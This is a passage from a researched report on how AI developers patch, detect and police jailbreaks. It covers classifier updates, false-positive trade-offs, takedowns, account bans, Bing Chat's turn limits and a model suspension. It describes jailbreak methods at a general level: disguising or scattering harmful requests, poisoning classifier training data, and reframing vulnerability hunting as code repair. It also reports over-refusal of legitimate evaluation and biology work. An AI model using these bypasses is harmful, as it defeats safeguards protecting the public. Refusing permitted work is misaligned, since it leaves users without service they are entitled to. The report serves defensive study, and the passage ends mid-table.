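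Retraining can also make the model worse at ordinary work. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The researchers planted a hidden weakness that made 98.6 per cent of attacks succeed, then retrained the model using partial knowledge of how the attack worked. The success rate fell to 4.3 per cent, but the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 47.5 to 42.9, and its score on a strict test of following instructions fell from 74.9 to 60.6. Retraining with full knowledge of the attack cut the success rate to zero but lowered the instruction score to 53.2. A planted weakness differs from one that a user finds by prompting, and a large developer could probably retrain with less damage.

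### Updating a classifier step by step

A classifier that nobody updates will miss many new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard that caught 72 per cent of plainly worded unsafe prompts. When the researchers disguised the prompts in three ways that were not in its training data, the classifier caught 50, 20 and 12 per cent.

An update starts with examples of the new attack, though one confirmed example may be enough. Examples might come from a public post, a bug bounty report or the developer's own logs. Peng's approach assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, even if it could not do so beforehand. This is realistic because monitoring can spend more time on each answer than a live filter can.

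The developer also needs a clear statement of what to block. Anthropic writes this as a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A constitution for chemical weapons might forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals and permit explanations of school chemistry. The permitted categories are essential because they supply harmless training examples that closely resemble the forbidden ones.

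A language model then writes variants of the attack, a step Peng's team call "jailbreak proliferation". Their generator applied the style of a known jailbreak to other harmful requests, producing 1,000 variants for each family. When they trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded on average across both test sets, compared with about 1.3 per cent when they used the full set of variants. Sharma's team also add variety in other ways, including translation and paraphrase.

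The developer trains the classifier on these variants mixed with harmless requests, then sets its blocking threshold. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. On multi-message WildChat conversations, for example, the whole system could refuse at most half a percentage point more harmless requests than the model without classifiers. Peng's team instead kept the refusal rate where it had been before the update. Holding that rate fixed is a good check on a patch, because a classifier can always catch more attacks by blocking more requests of every kind.

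Next, the developer tests the classifier on attacks held out of its training data. Sharma's team assembled 5,681 attempts using techniques and transformations not found in that data.

The developer also has to test on ordinary traffic, because a public collection of conversations may not resemble what its own users ask. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran a new system for a month from 1 December 2025 in "shadow deployment", where the classifier scores real requests but its decisions do not affect the answers. This lets the developer count how many people it would have blocked without blocking anyone.

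Even a good classifier can fail because of the software around it. During Anthropic's first large trial, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) before the system cut them off. More training would not have solved this problem, which the team fixed by examining the deployment.

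After releasing a patch, the developer checks its logs for variants of the jailbreak that still work and watches for complaints from users whose harmless requests the patch has blocked. Complaints can reveal mistakes that testing missed, since a test set can easily leave out a profession or an unusual way of working. But they undercount wrongly blocked requests, because many people will rephrase or switch to another product without telling anyone.

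### The safety margin and false positives

A classifier makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous requests. If the developer set the threshold exactly where it believed harmful requests began, the classifier would underrate some harmful requests slightly and let them through. A safety margin allows for these errors by moving the threshold so that the classifier also blocks some harmless requests close to the line.

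Anthropic says the margin for cybersecurity overlaps with requests for low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or testing encryption protocols. It wants to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The margin also means a weak disguise may achieve only a minor jailbreak. To obtain dangerous material, the attacker needs a disguise strong enough to get a request past the whole margin.

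But harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones on most services, so even a small rate of false positives affects many people. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day and 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones:

- Harmful requests stopped: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Harmless requests blocked: 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

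The service blocks about 505 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, so a block is very weak evidence that a particular user meant harm.

Suppose a stricter threshold would catch the hundredth harmful request but double the rate of false positives. The developer would block another 50,000 harmless requests a day to stop one more harmful one. That might be worthwhile if the harmful request could help someone make a biological weapon, but clearly not if it was for explicit lyrics. The calculation also treats harmful requests as separate events, but if one persistent attacker sends all 100, the one that gets through may be all they need.

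How much a false positive inconveniences a user depends partly on what happens to the blocked request. When Fable 5's biology classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to Claude Opus 5, which is weaker at biology. For someone asking about a blood test, this is much less annoying than a refusal, but it may not help a professional biologist much if they need Fable 5's abilities.

False positives can also affect one group much more than others. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, so biologists were affected most, while programmers could use the model normally. Anthropic says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

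Anthropic narrowed this margin in August 2026. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful requests and advanced dual-use research. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. Anthropic attributes the drop to the classifier's improved ability to distinguish harmless requests from risky ones. If so, the update gave up less protection than simply raising the threshold would have, though Anthropic did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update.

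### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic's early 2025 work on Constitutional Classifiers tested this approach on a much larger scale. The system checked the user's request and the model's answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

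About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitting 113 reports. No participant obtained answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards. However, this prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product.

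Anthropic then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. Compared with running the model alone, it needed 23.7 per cent more computing. It also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, so the service with 10 million daily requests would refuse about 38,000 more a day.

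The best evidence of robustness and the best evidence of practicality therefore come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype that refused almost half of all traffic. The version that added few refusals faced automated attacks, which may miss tricks a person would think of.

Sharma's team also compared the safeguards on a sample of prompts from the human trial. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14 per cent. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 per cent. The starting rate was low, probably because many participants had reworded the questions until they no longer asked for anything very harmful. Still, the comparison suggests that updating classifiers is a better use of a developer's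 time than training the model to refuse more.

Further testing found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier could not recognise it as harmful. These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two attacks, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

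Anthropic's main change was to have a classifier read the request and the answer together. Anthropic explains that an answer that looks harmless by itself is easier to identify as harmful beside the request that produced it. The new "exchange classifier" needed 50 per cent more computation than the original pair of classifiers, so Anthropic added a first check that needs little computation. In the final system, a probe examines every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. About 5.5 per cent of live traffic went to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal.

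| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals of live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The computational savings are large and easy to measure. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, the service in the earlier example would block about 5,000 requests a day instead of 50,000.

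The improvement in robustness is less certain. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious jailbreak, compared with the 3.7 expected at the original design's rate. If such discoveries occur independently, testers would still have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none in a system no better than the original. Cunningham's team also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series, which makes the rates harder to compare.

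No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak of the two-classifier system or the final system. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of the two-classifier system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A reward programme can therefore miss attacks that a well-equipped specialist would find.

### Attacks on updated defences

In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks. An attacker using it needs to know only whether the service blocks each request. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. In more than 3,700 hours of earlier human testing, only one attack had fully succeeded against them. The method also defeated OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

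Anthropic reproduced the attack and looked for defences. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's preliminary analysis, training a classifier on successful attacks may help it detect new ones from the same method, which is the principle behind Peng's approach. Probes may also resist the attack better than classifiers that read text, which favours the newer system. Choosing at random between two similar classifiers for each request may help too, because an attacker would find it harder to learn from their mixed decisions, even if each classifier is vulnerable alone. Anthropic says only that these measures may help, so none should be treated as a proven fix.

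Other researchers have defeated detectors by designing an attack for each one. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports such tests on four published detectors. One of them, HiddenDetect, caught almost none of the attacks designed for it. Those attacks obtained a harmful answer undetected 78 per cent of the time on Llama 2 and 90 per cent on Vicuna. These are small, old open-weight models, and the attacks drew on their internal activity, which users of a hosted model cannot see. The results are most useful as a warning against testing patches only on old attacks.

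An attacker may also be able to corrupt the update. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when malicious submissions enter the examples from which a developer generates variants. It reports that Anthropic uses Peng's approach in its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. However, the experiments used Meta's Llama Guard 4, so they do not show that anyone has corrupted Anthropic's classifiers.

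In their experiments, 18 malicious submissions were enough to corrupt 1 per cent of the training data. The resulting classifier could block up to 100 per cent of harmless requests in a format the attacker chose, or miss up to 96 per cent of jailbreaks that contained a feature the attacker chose. Generating variants of a few examples helps a classifier generalise, but it also increases the influence of any malicious example among them.

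In a test aimed at legal questions, the classifier wrongly blocked 98 per cent of them, while the average for subjects outside the target was 4.7 per cent across the experiments. A developer that looked only at its overall refusal rate could miss a failure confined to a small subject. It would do better to check refusals by subject and inspect the generated variants before training on them, but both checks take time, which is a problem when a public jailbreak needs a quick patch.

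### Silent patches

Developers often patch jailbreaks without explaining what they changed. For example, VentureBeat gave no date or description of OpenAI's patch for the prompt that jailbroke GPT-4o at launch. OpenAI might have blocked a string, updated a classifier or changed the model. Pliny claimed that small wording changes made supposedly patched prompts work again, which would fit either a string filter or a classifier update that generalised badly.

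A later case is better documented. The researcher Dave Kuszmar found a way to get prohibited answers from GPT-4o and reported it through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and companies handle security flaws. CERT/CC's note VU#733789, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), records that the center notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. CERT/CC published the note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025.

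When CERT/CC tested the flaw, ChatGPT repeatedly removed the user's prompt, displayed a message that the prompt violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway, several times in a row. Some safeguard had evidently detected the problem without stopping the answer, so the right patch might have been to make that detection block the answer, rather than to teach the model to refuse another kind of request.

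The note says that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability" but does not say when, in which layer, or whether altered versions of the jailbreak still work. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked the finder and said the company was constantly making its models more robust "while also maintaining the models' usefulness and task performance". The note lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and says CERT/CC has received no vendor statement, even though it quotes the spokesperson, so even the official record does not make clear what OpenAI told CERT/CC.

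Developers have good reason to keep some details secret. If a developer announced that it had blocked a certain phrase, attackers would know what to change. Peng's team warn that attackers who know how a response system works may design attacks around it. Sharma's team left out some details of their classifiers for security, and *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* omits detailed findings about safeguards still in use.

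Withholding whether a patch exists gives much less protection. Anyone with the old prompt can try it again in a minute, and UK AISI's attack shows how much an attacker can learn from blocked requests alone. Withholding this mainly leaves people who aren't attacking the model uninformed. A business that uses the API, for example, may notice new refusals without knowing whether they are deliberate.

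A UK AISI researcher whose team has worked privately with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix attacks says in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that progress is hard to follow from outside. Social media posts make models look very easy to break, while some company papers make them look hard to break.

A developer could publish the date of a patch, the attack success rates before and after it, and the change in false positives, while keeping the attack and the classifier's design secret. It should give separate success rates for the original prompt and for altered versions. Anthropic did part of this for Fable 5 in June 2026, when it announced that its new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more coding requests that were harmless. It did not say how many more, or how well the classifier handled variations of the technique.

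## Removing shared jailbreaks and banning accounts

A good patch takes time to build and test, and a public jailbreak can spread in the meantime. A developer can act faster by removing the tool that spreads the jailbreak, closing the accounts of people who misuse the model, or limiting how long anyone can talk to it. These measures don't fix the model, so anyone who can reach the weakness another way can still exploit it.

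### The GODMODE takedown

OpenAI lets users build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with built-in instructions. The builder describes in ordinary language how the chatbot should behave, and can also give it documents or connect it to outside services. Other people can use the chatbot without seeing the instructions.

On 29 May 2024, 16 days after GPT-4o's launch, Pliny posted a custom GPT named GODMODE GPT with a jailbreak prompt built in. People only had to open a page and type a question, without finding and pasting a prompt themselves. Pliny's screenshots showed it explaining how to make illegal drugs and napalm. Journalists at Futurism tried it, and BGR reports that it told them how to hotwire a car.

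The post spread on X, Futurism wrote about it, and OpenAI removed the GPT within hours. OpenAI told Futurism only that it knew of the GPT and had "taken action due to a violation of our policies". OpenAI did not respond when Futurism asked about the technique, according to Tom's Hardware.

The takedown ended one-click access, which had made GODMODE more dangerous than a pasted prompt. But Pliny still had the instructions, the screenshots stayed online, and OpenAI had no control over copies elsewhere, such as Pliny's launch-day prompt, which VentureBeat had printed in full. People were exchanging jailbreaks long before GODMODE. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) described how a user of Jailbreak Chat, a site for sharing jailbreaks, sent its founder a new prompt for GPT-4.

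GODMODE's instructions were on OpenAI's own servers, so OpenAI could have used them to train a classifier. BGR's writer was certain that OpenAI had also blocked similar instructions, but gave no evidence. The writer advised people not to share a jailbreak if they wanted it to keep working.

### OpenAI's enforcement steps

OpenAI sets out its options in a transparency report that it published under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The report covers 17 February to 31 December 2024, which includes the GODMODE takedown. For a custom GPT, the steps run from a slight loss of visibility to the loss of the builder's account:

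| Step | Who can still use the GPT |
|---|---|
| Keep it off the GPT Store's home page | Anyone who finds it in the store, OpenAI's public directory |
| Remove it from the store | Presumably anyone who has a direct link |
| Restrict it to its creator | The creator |
| Close the creator's account | Nobody, unless someone rebuilds it under another account |

OpenAI can also disable the link to a shared conversation or stop a user from sharing conversations. This matters for jailbreaks because a shared conversation may show the whole prompt and proof that it worked.

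The response depends on the policy or law at issue, the severity of the violation and the user's record. OpenAI closes accounts only in egregious cases, such as when a user uploads child sexual abuse material or repeatedly uploads other forbidden content. An automated system tracks each account's violations and warns users that they may lose their accounts. If the misuse continues, OpenAI may withdraw access to one service or close the account. Human reviewers typically judge the individual violations that can lead to closure, and users can generally appeal to a person.

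OpenAI's software also checks custom GPTs when builders first make them shareable and again when builders submit them to the store. If that check was already running in May 2024, it failed to stop GODMODE. OpenAI did not say which step it took against GODMODE or whether it acted against Pliny's account.

### How consistently OpenAI applies its rules

OpenAI removed GODMODE quickly but has left up many lesser-known GPTs that appear to break its rules. In 2024, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* listed virtual girlfriends and academic fraud among the store's problems. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested such GPTs by asking them to break the rules.

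The researchers searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", found 821 GPTs and were able to test 782 of them. GPT-4o wrote five direct requests for each GPT based on its store description, and a script entered them on the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o then judged the answers against a more detailed version of OpenAI's policies that the researchers had written. The researchers counted a GPT as non-compliant if any of its answers broke the rules. On 40 answers that a person had also labelled, GPT-4o's judgements were about 97.5 per cent accurate.

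By this standard, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7 per cent) were non-compliant. The non-compliance rate was 98 per cent for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4 per cent for cybersecurity ones. Popular GPTs were hardly more likely to comply than obscure ones.

These figures describe GPTs that the researchers searched for, not the whole store. OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, omits that qualification. The overall rate also depends heavily on how many romantic GPTs were in the sample. Still, OpenAI forbids GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, and anyone could find them by searching the store for "girlfriend".

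The low cybersecurity rate is more reassuring, but the researchers used no jailbreaks and warn that GPTs that passed may still fail against cleverer prompts. One cybersecurity GPT helped with a monitoring tool when the request didn't mention consent, but refused when told that the target had not consented.

Rodriguez and colleagues also sent the requests to ordinary ChatGPT. In the 688 cases they could repeat, the custom GPTs had broken the rules 382 times (55.5 per cent), while GPT-4 without customisation did so 362 times (52.6 per cent). Removing most of these GPTs would therefore deprive users of little. The main exceptions were romantic GPTs with elaborate personas, some of which advertised similar chatbots on other sites. GODMODE was a different case because its builder designed it to remove safeguards that ordinary ChatGPT still had.

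The researchers emailed OpenAI their evidence. Five days later, OpenAI expressed interest and asked them to report each GPT separately through a public form, which the researchers considered unfeasible for so many. After another two weeks, seven of the 459 GPTs the study had flagged (1.5 per cent) were gone, including some that simulated romantic partners or helped with hacking.

Cost doesn't seem to explain the gap. The researchers spent $10.06 on writing the requests and judging the answers, or a little over a cent per GPT, excluding the cost of the conversations. They estimate that five minutes of human review would cost about $1.25. At the automated rate, OpenAI could screen 100,000 GPTs for roughly $1,300 and have people check only the ones that failed. OpenAI acted far faster on the one GPT that news outlets covered, which suggests that publicity affects enforcement more than the written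 rules imply.

### Banning people who jailbreak

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune in 2023 that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models and learns from what they do. However, it treats users differently if they continually send prompts that violate its policies.

Pliny, who publicly jailbreaks models, told VentureBeat in 2024 that they had received a "fair share of warnings" but that no developer had ever banned them. Pliny also said that developers had contacted them and seemed impressed by their work. They thought most companies regarded public jailbreaking as a service, because "in a way we're helping do their job for them".

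OpenAI banned Pliny in 2025, then reinstated them. A developer might reverse a ban because a reviewer found a mistake, because it decided that a well-known tester deserved an exception, or because the ban was attracting criticism. The reversal alone doesn't show which reason applied or what Pliny may do without being banned again, so other testers can't learn much from it about what OpenAI allows.

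Counting violations is a poor way to tell researchers from criminals. A tester has to send forbidden requests repeatedly to measure an attack success rate, while a criminal may stop after one useful answer. Rodriguez and his co-authors sent about 3,900 requests designed to elicit violations. Reviewers can look for better evidence in what the user does next, such as asking for help targeting a named victim. Some developers also offer safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test their systems in good faith.

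A ban also has little effect if the person can return with a new email address. It works better when a new account requires a payment method or an identity check, or starts with tighter limits. Microsoft required people to sign in to use the full version of Bing's chatbot. *The new Bing* (Microsoft, 2023) explains that this discouraged abuse and helped the company act against people who broke its code of conduct.

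### Limiting conversations on Bing Chat

Microsoft also restricted everyone's use of the chatbot later known as Bing Chat, which it had introduced to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. The chatbot insulted some testers or professed its love to them. Others got it to reveal its internal codename and hidden modes of behaviour, according to Windows Latest (2023).

On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) per conversation and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long conversations could confuse the model. Microsoft was responding to odd behaviour in general, not just to jailbreaks. A short limit also obstructs jailbreaks that build up to a forbidden request over many messages, but not those that work in a single message.

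Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1 per cent figure understates the effect of the five-turn limit, which cuts off every conversation that would have run longer than five turns, and Microsoft did not say how many of those there were.

Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that ordinary users complained on social media. Anyone drafting a long text or refining a search had to start over every few minutes, and the chatbot lost the earlier conversation each time. Normal web searches had also been counting towards the daily total, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again*.

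Bing's chatbot was limited in other ways at about the same time. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that it would no longer discuss itself. Windows Latest found that it had also stopped producing questionnaires, which were harmless and had no obvious connection to the earlier problems.

Microsoft began loosening the limits four days after it imposed them, and added a counter so users could see when a conversation was about to end. Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* and *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) record the later increases.

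| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| March | 8, then 10 | 120 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft's limits were a reasonable emergency measure because it could impose them at once and they addressed the cause it had identified. Meanwhile, it kept changing the product daily. But a limit on everyone affects far more harmless users than a ban does, and withdrawing a whole model affects them much more severely.

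### When removal works and when it fails

The case for removal is strongest when a shared tool lets unskilled people use a jailbreak that would otherwise take some effort. A takedown reduces what the Frontier Model Forum's framework calls ease of deployment but doesn't change the capability gain, so a skilled attacker who has the prompt loses almost nothing. The developer should therefore remove the tool at once and start on a patch without waiting to see whether the takedown works.

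Closing accounts makes the most sense when a few people cause much of the trouble. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical GPTs, found that a few creators had built a large share of the non-compliant ones. Removing those GPTs one at a time leaves their creators free to build more. The study also found an accessible privacy policy for only 73 of 170 medical GPTs that could connect to outside services. A GPT that sends health information elsewhere without explanation may deserve removal even if its answers are harmless.

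Removing a jailbreak can draw attention to it. After GODMODE was taken down, news coverage included the takedown, and both Tom's Hardware and BGR described what the tool had been able to do. Some of their readers presumably went looking for the prompt. A developer can't avoid this entirely, but it has less reason to hurry to remove a tool that few people have noticed and that produces nothing dangerous.

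Bans can also leave a developer with less information. Someone who loses an account can no longer check whether a patch works, and may post the next jailbreak publicly instead of reporting it, or move to an open-weight model where the developer sees nothing. Even an abusive account can be useful for a short time, because its logs may show how an attack is changing. The developer therefore has reason to save the evidence before closing the account, but not to leave it open while someone is getting real help with an attack.

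## Suspending a whole model: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a US government order. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) call this the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. Unlike a takedown or a ban, which leaves the model running for everyone else, a suspension stops all legitimate use of the model along with every jailbreak.

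Pliny had publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic and press accounts trace the order to a different finding in an unpublished report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations |
| Soon after launch | Pliny claims to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic disputes it |
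| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury Secretary about his researchers' finding |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### The launch on 9 June

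Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies look for flaws in critical software before attackers find them. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, in April, so it could justify releasing Fable 5 to the public two months later only if Fable 5's safeguards worked.

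Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on this problem in the month before launch. It enlarged the safety margin for cybersecurity, passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and told users when it did so. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

They interrupted some kinds of work more often than that average suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 per cent.

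Anthropic also reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. It said an outside partner had sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences, and that the model had complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

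The bounty and the partner's test focused on universal jailbreaks and openly harmful requests. They provide much less evidence about requests that look like ordinary software maintenance, the kind Amazon's researchers tried.

Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, so it required business customers to let it keep their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days. This allowed its staff to investigate new attacks, including any spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy had real downsides with customers.

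### Pliny's public claim

Shortly after the launch, Pliny, now calling themselves Pliny the Liberator, announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have used sophisticated prompting methods with several AI agents. They posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what they said was the model's system prompt.

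Anthropic replied that Pliny had overcome the model's refusals but not its classifiers. After examining the examples, it also told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

The first part of that reply is plausible, since a question about a dangerous chemical would often fall back to the older model, Opus 4.8. But readers of the screenshots could not easily check which model had written each answer. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of Fable 5 and found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past its safeguards. Such a review is useful, but it can miss a well-disguised attack.

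Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim and left the model running. A finding from a company that had not posted anything led to the model's suspension.

### The Amazon report

Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards while testing them. Anthropic showed their paper to Katie Moussouris, who summarised it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and wrote new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

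Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to learn where a program is weak. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, while Moussouris mentions only test scripts. They may be describing the same thing, because one way to test a repair is to attempt the attack it should prevent.

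Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call already scheduled on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also stressed to Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models.

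### The order of 12 June

On Friday, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government considered the release a national security threat. The Commerce Department then gave the company 90 minutes.

Officials described a longer effort. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relies on Politico's reporting, reports that senior officials spent around 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a remark from the same Politico reporting that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". The 90-minute deadline may have come at the end of those talks, but the accounts still conflict on whether Anthropic had any warning.

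Ninety minutes was too short for most patches. Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new classifier in that time, and a stricter version of the old one might not have caught requests that looked like ordinary repairs. It could perhaps have sent all code-repair requests to Opus 4.8. That would have disabled one of Fable 5's main uses but still been less drastic than withdrawing the model.

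The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required Anthropic to get government approval before providing either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the US "deemed export" standard treats giving them controlled technology as exporting it. Blocking users in other countries would therefore not have satisfied the order. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 pm. Its other models remained available.

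Anthropic might have kept serving US citizens if it had been able to verify citizenship. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need citizenship checks. Such checks would intrude considerably on ordinary chatbot users, and they would not stop a citizen from jailbreaking the model.

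The order was also open to legal challenge. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because the order relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, particularly ones that people use only through an API. API users receive a model's answers but never a copy of the model.

### The government's case

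David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side on X the next day. His post is a second-hand account of the talks, based on conversations with people inside and outside government, and he presented it as what he believed to be true.

According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote in a post quoted by New Kerala (2026). Sacks found it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could deny the seriousness of "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon".

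Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also alleged Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer product online over safety. He said the administration had issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

The government had good reason to take the report seriously. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was one of these models with filters added. A respected company had got past those filters within days. Officials could not know in an afternoon whether the technique would also work on harder tasks. If it did, every day of delay would give more people a chance to find it.

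But Sacks assumed the jailbreak gave access to the "cyber weapon", which was the point in dispute. Mythos stood out because it could find several unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack on its own. Kahn reports that the technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock this ability.

It is also unclear what Amodei refused. Before the order, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that people could get the same results from other models, so it did resist withdrawing Fable 5. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic also refused to work on a fix, but it had trained one by the end of the month.

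### Anthropic's case and its comparison tests

Anthropic argued that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak. If one such jailbreak were enough to recall a model, it said, that standard would essentially stop all developers from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent and set out in law.

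Anthropic's argument depended on the finding being minor. In the weeks after the order, it gave other models the tasks from the Amazon report.

| Task in the Amazon report | Other models that did it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
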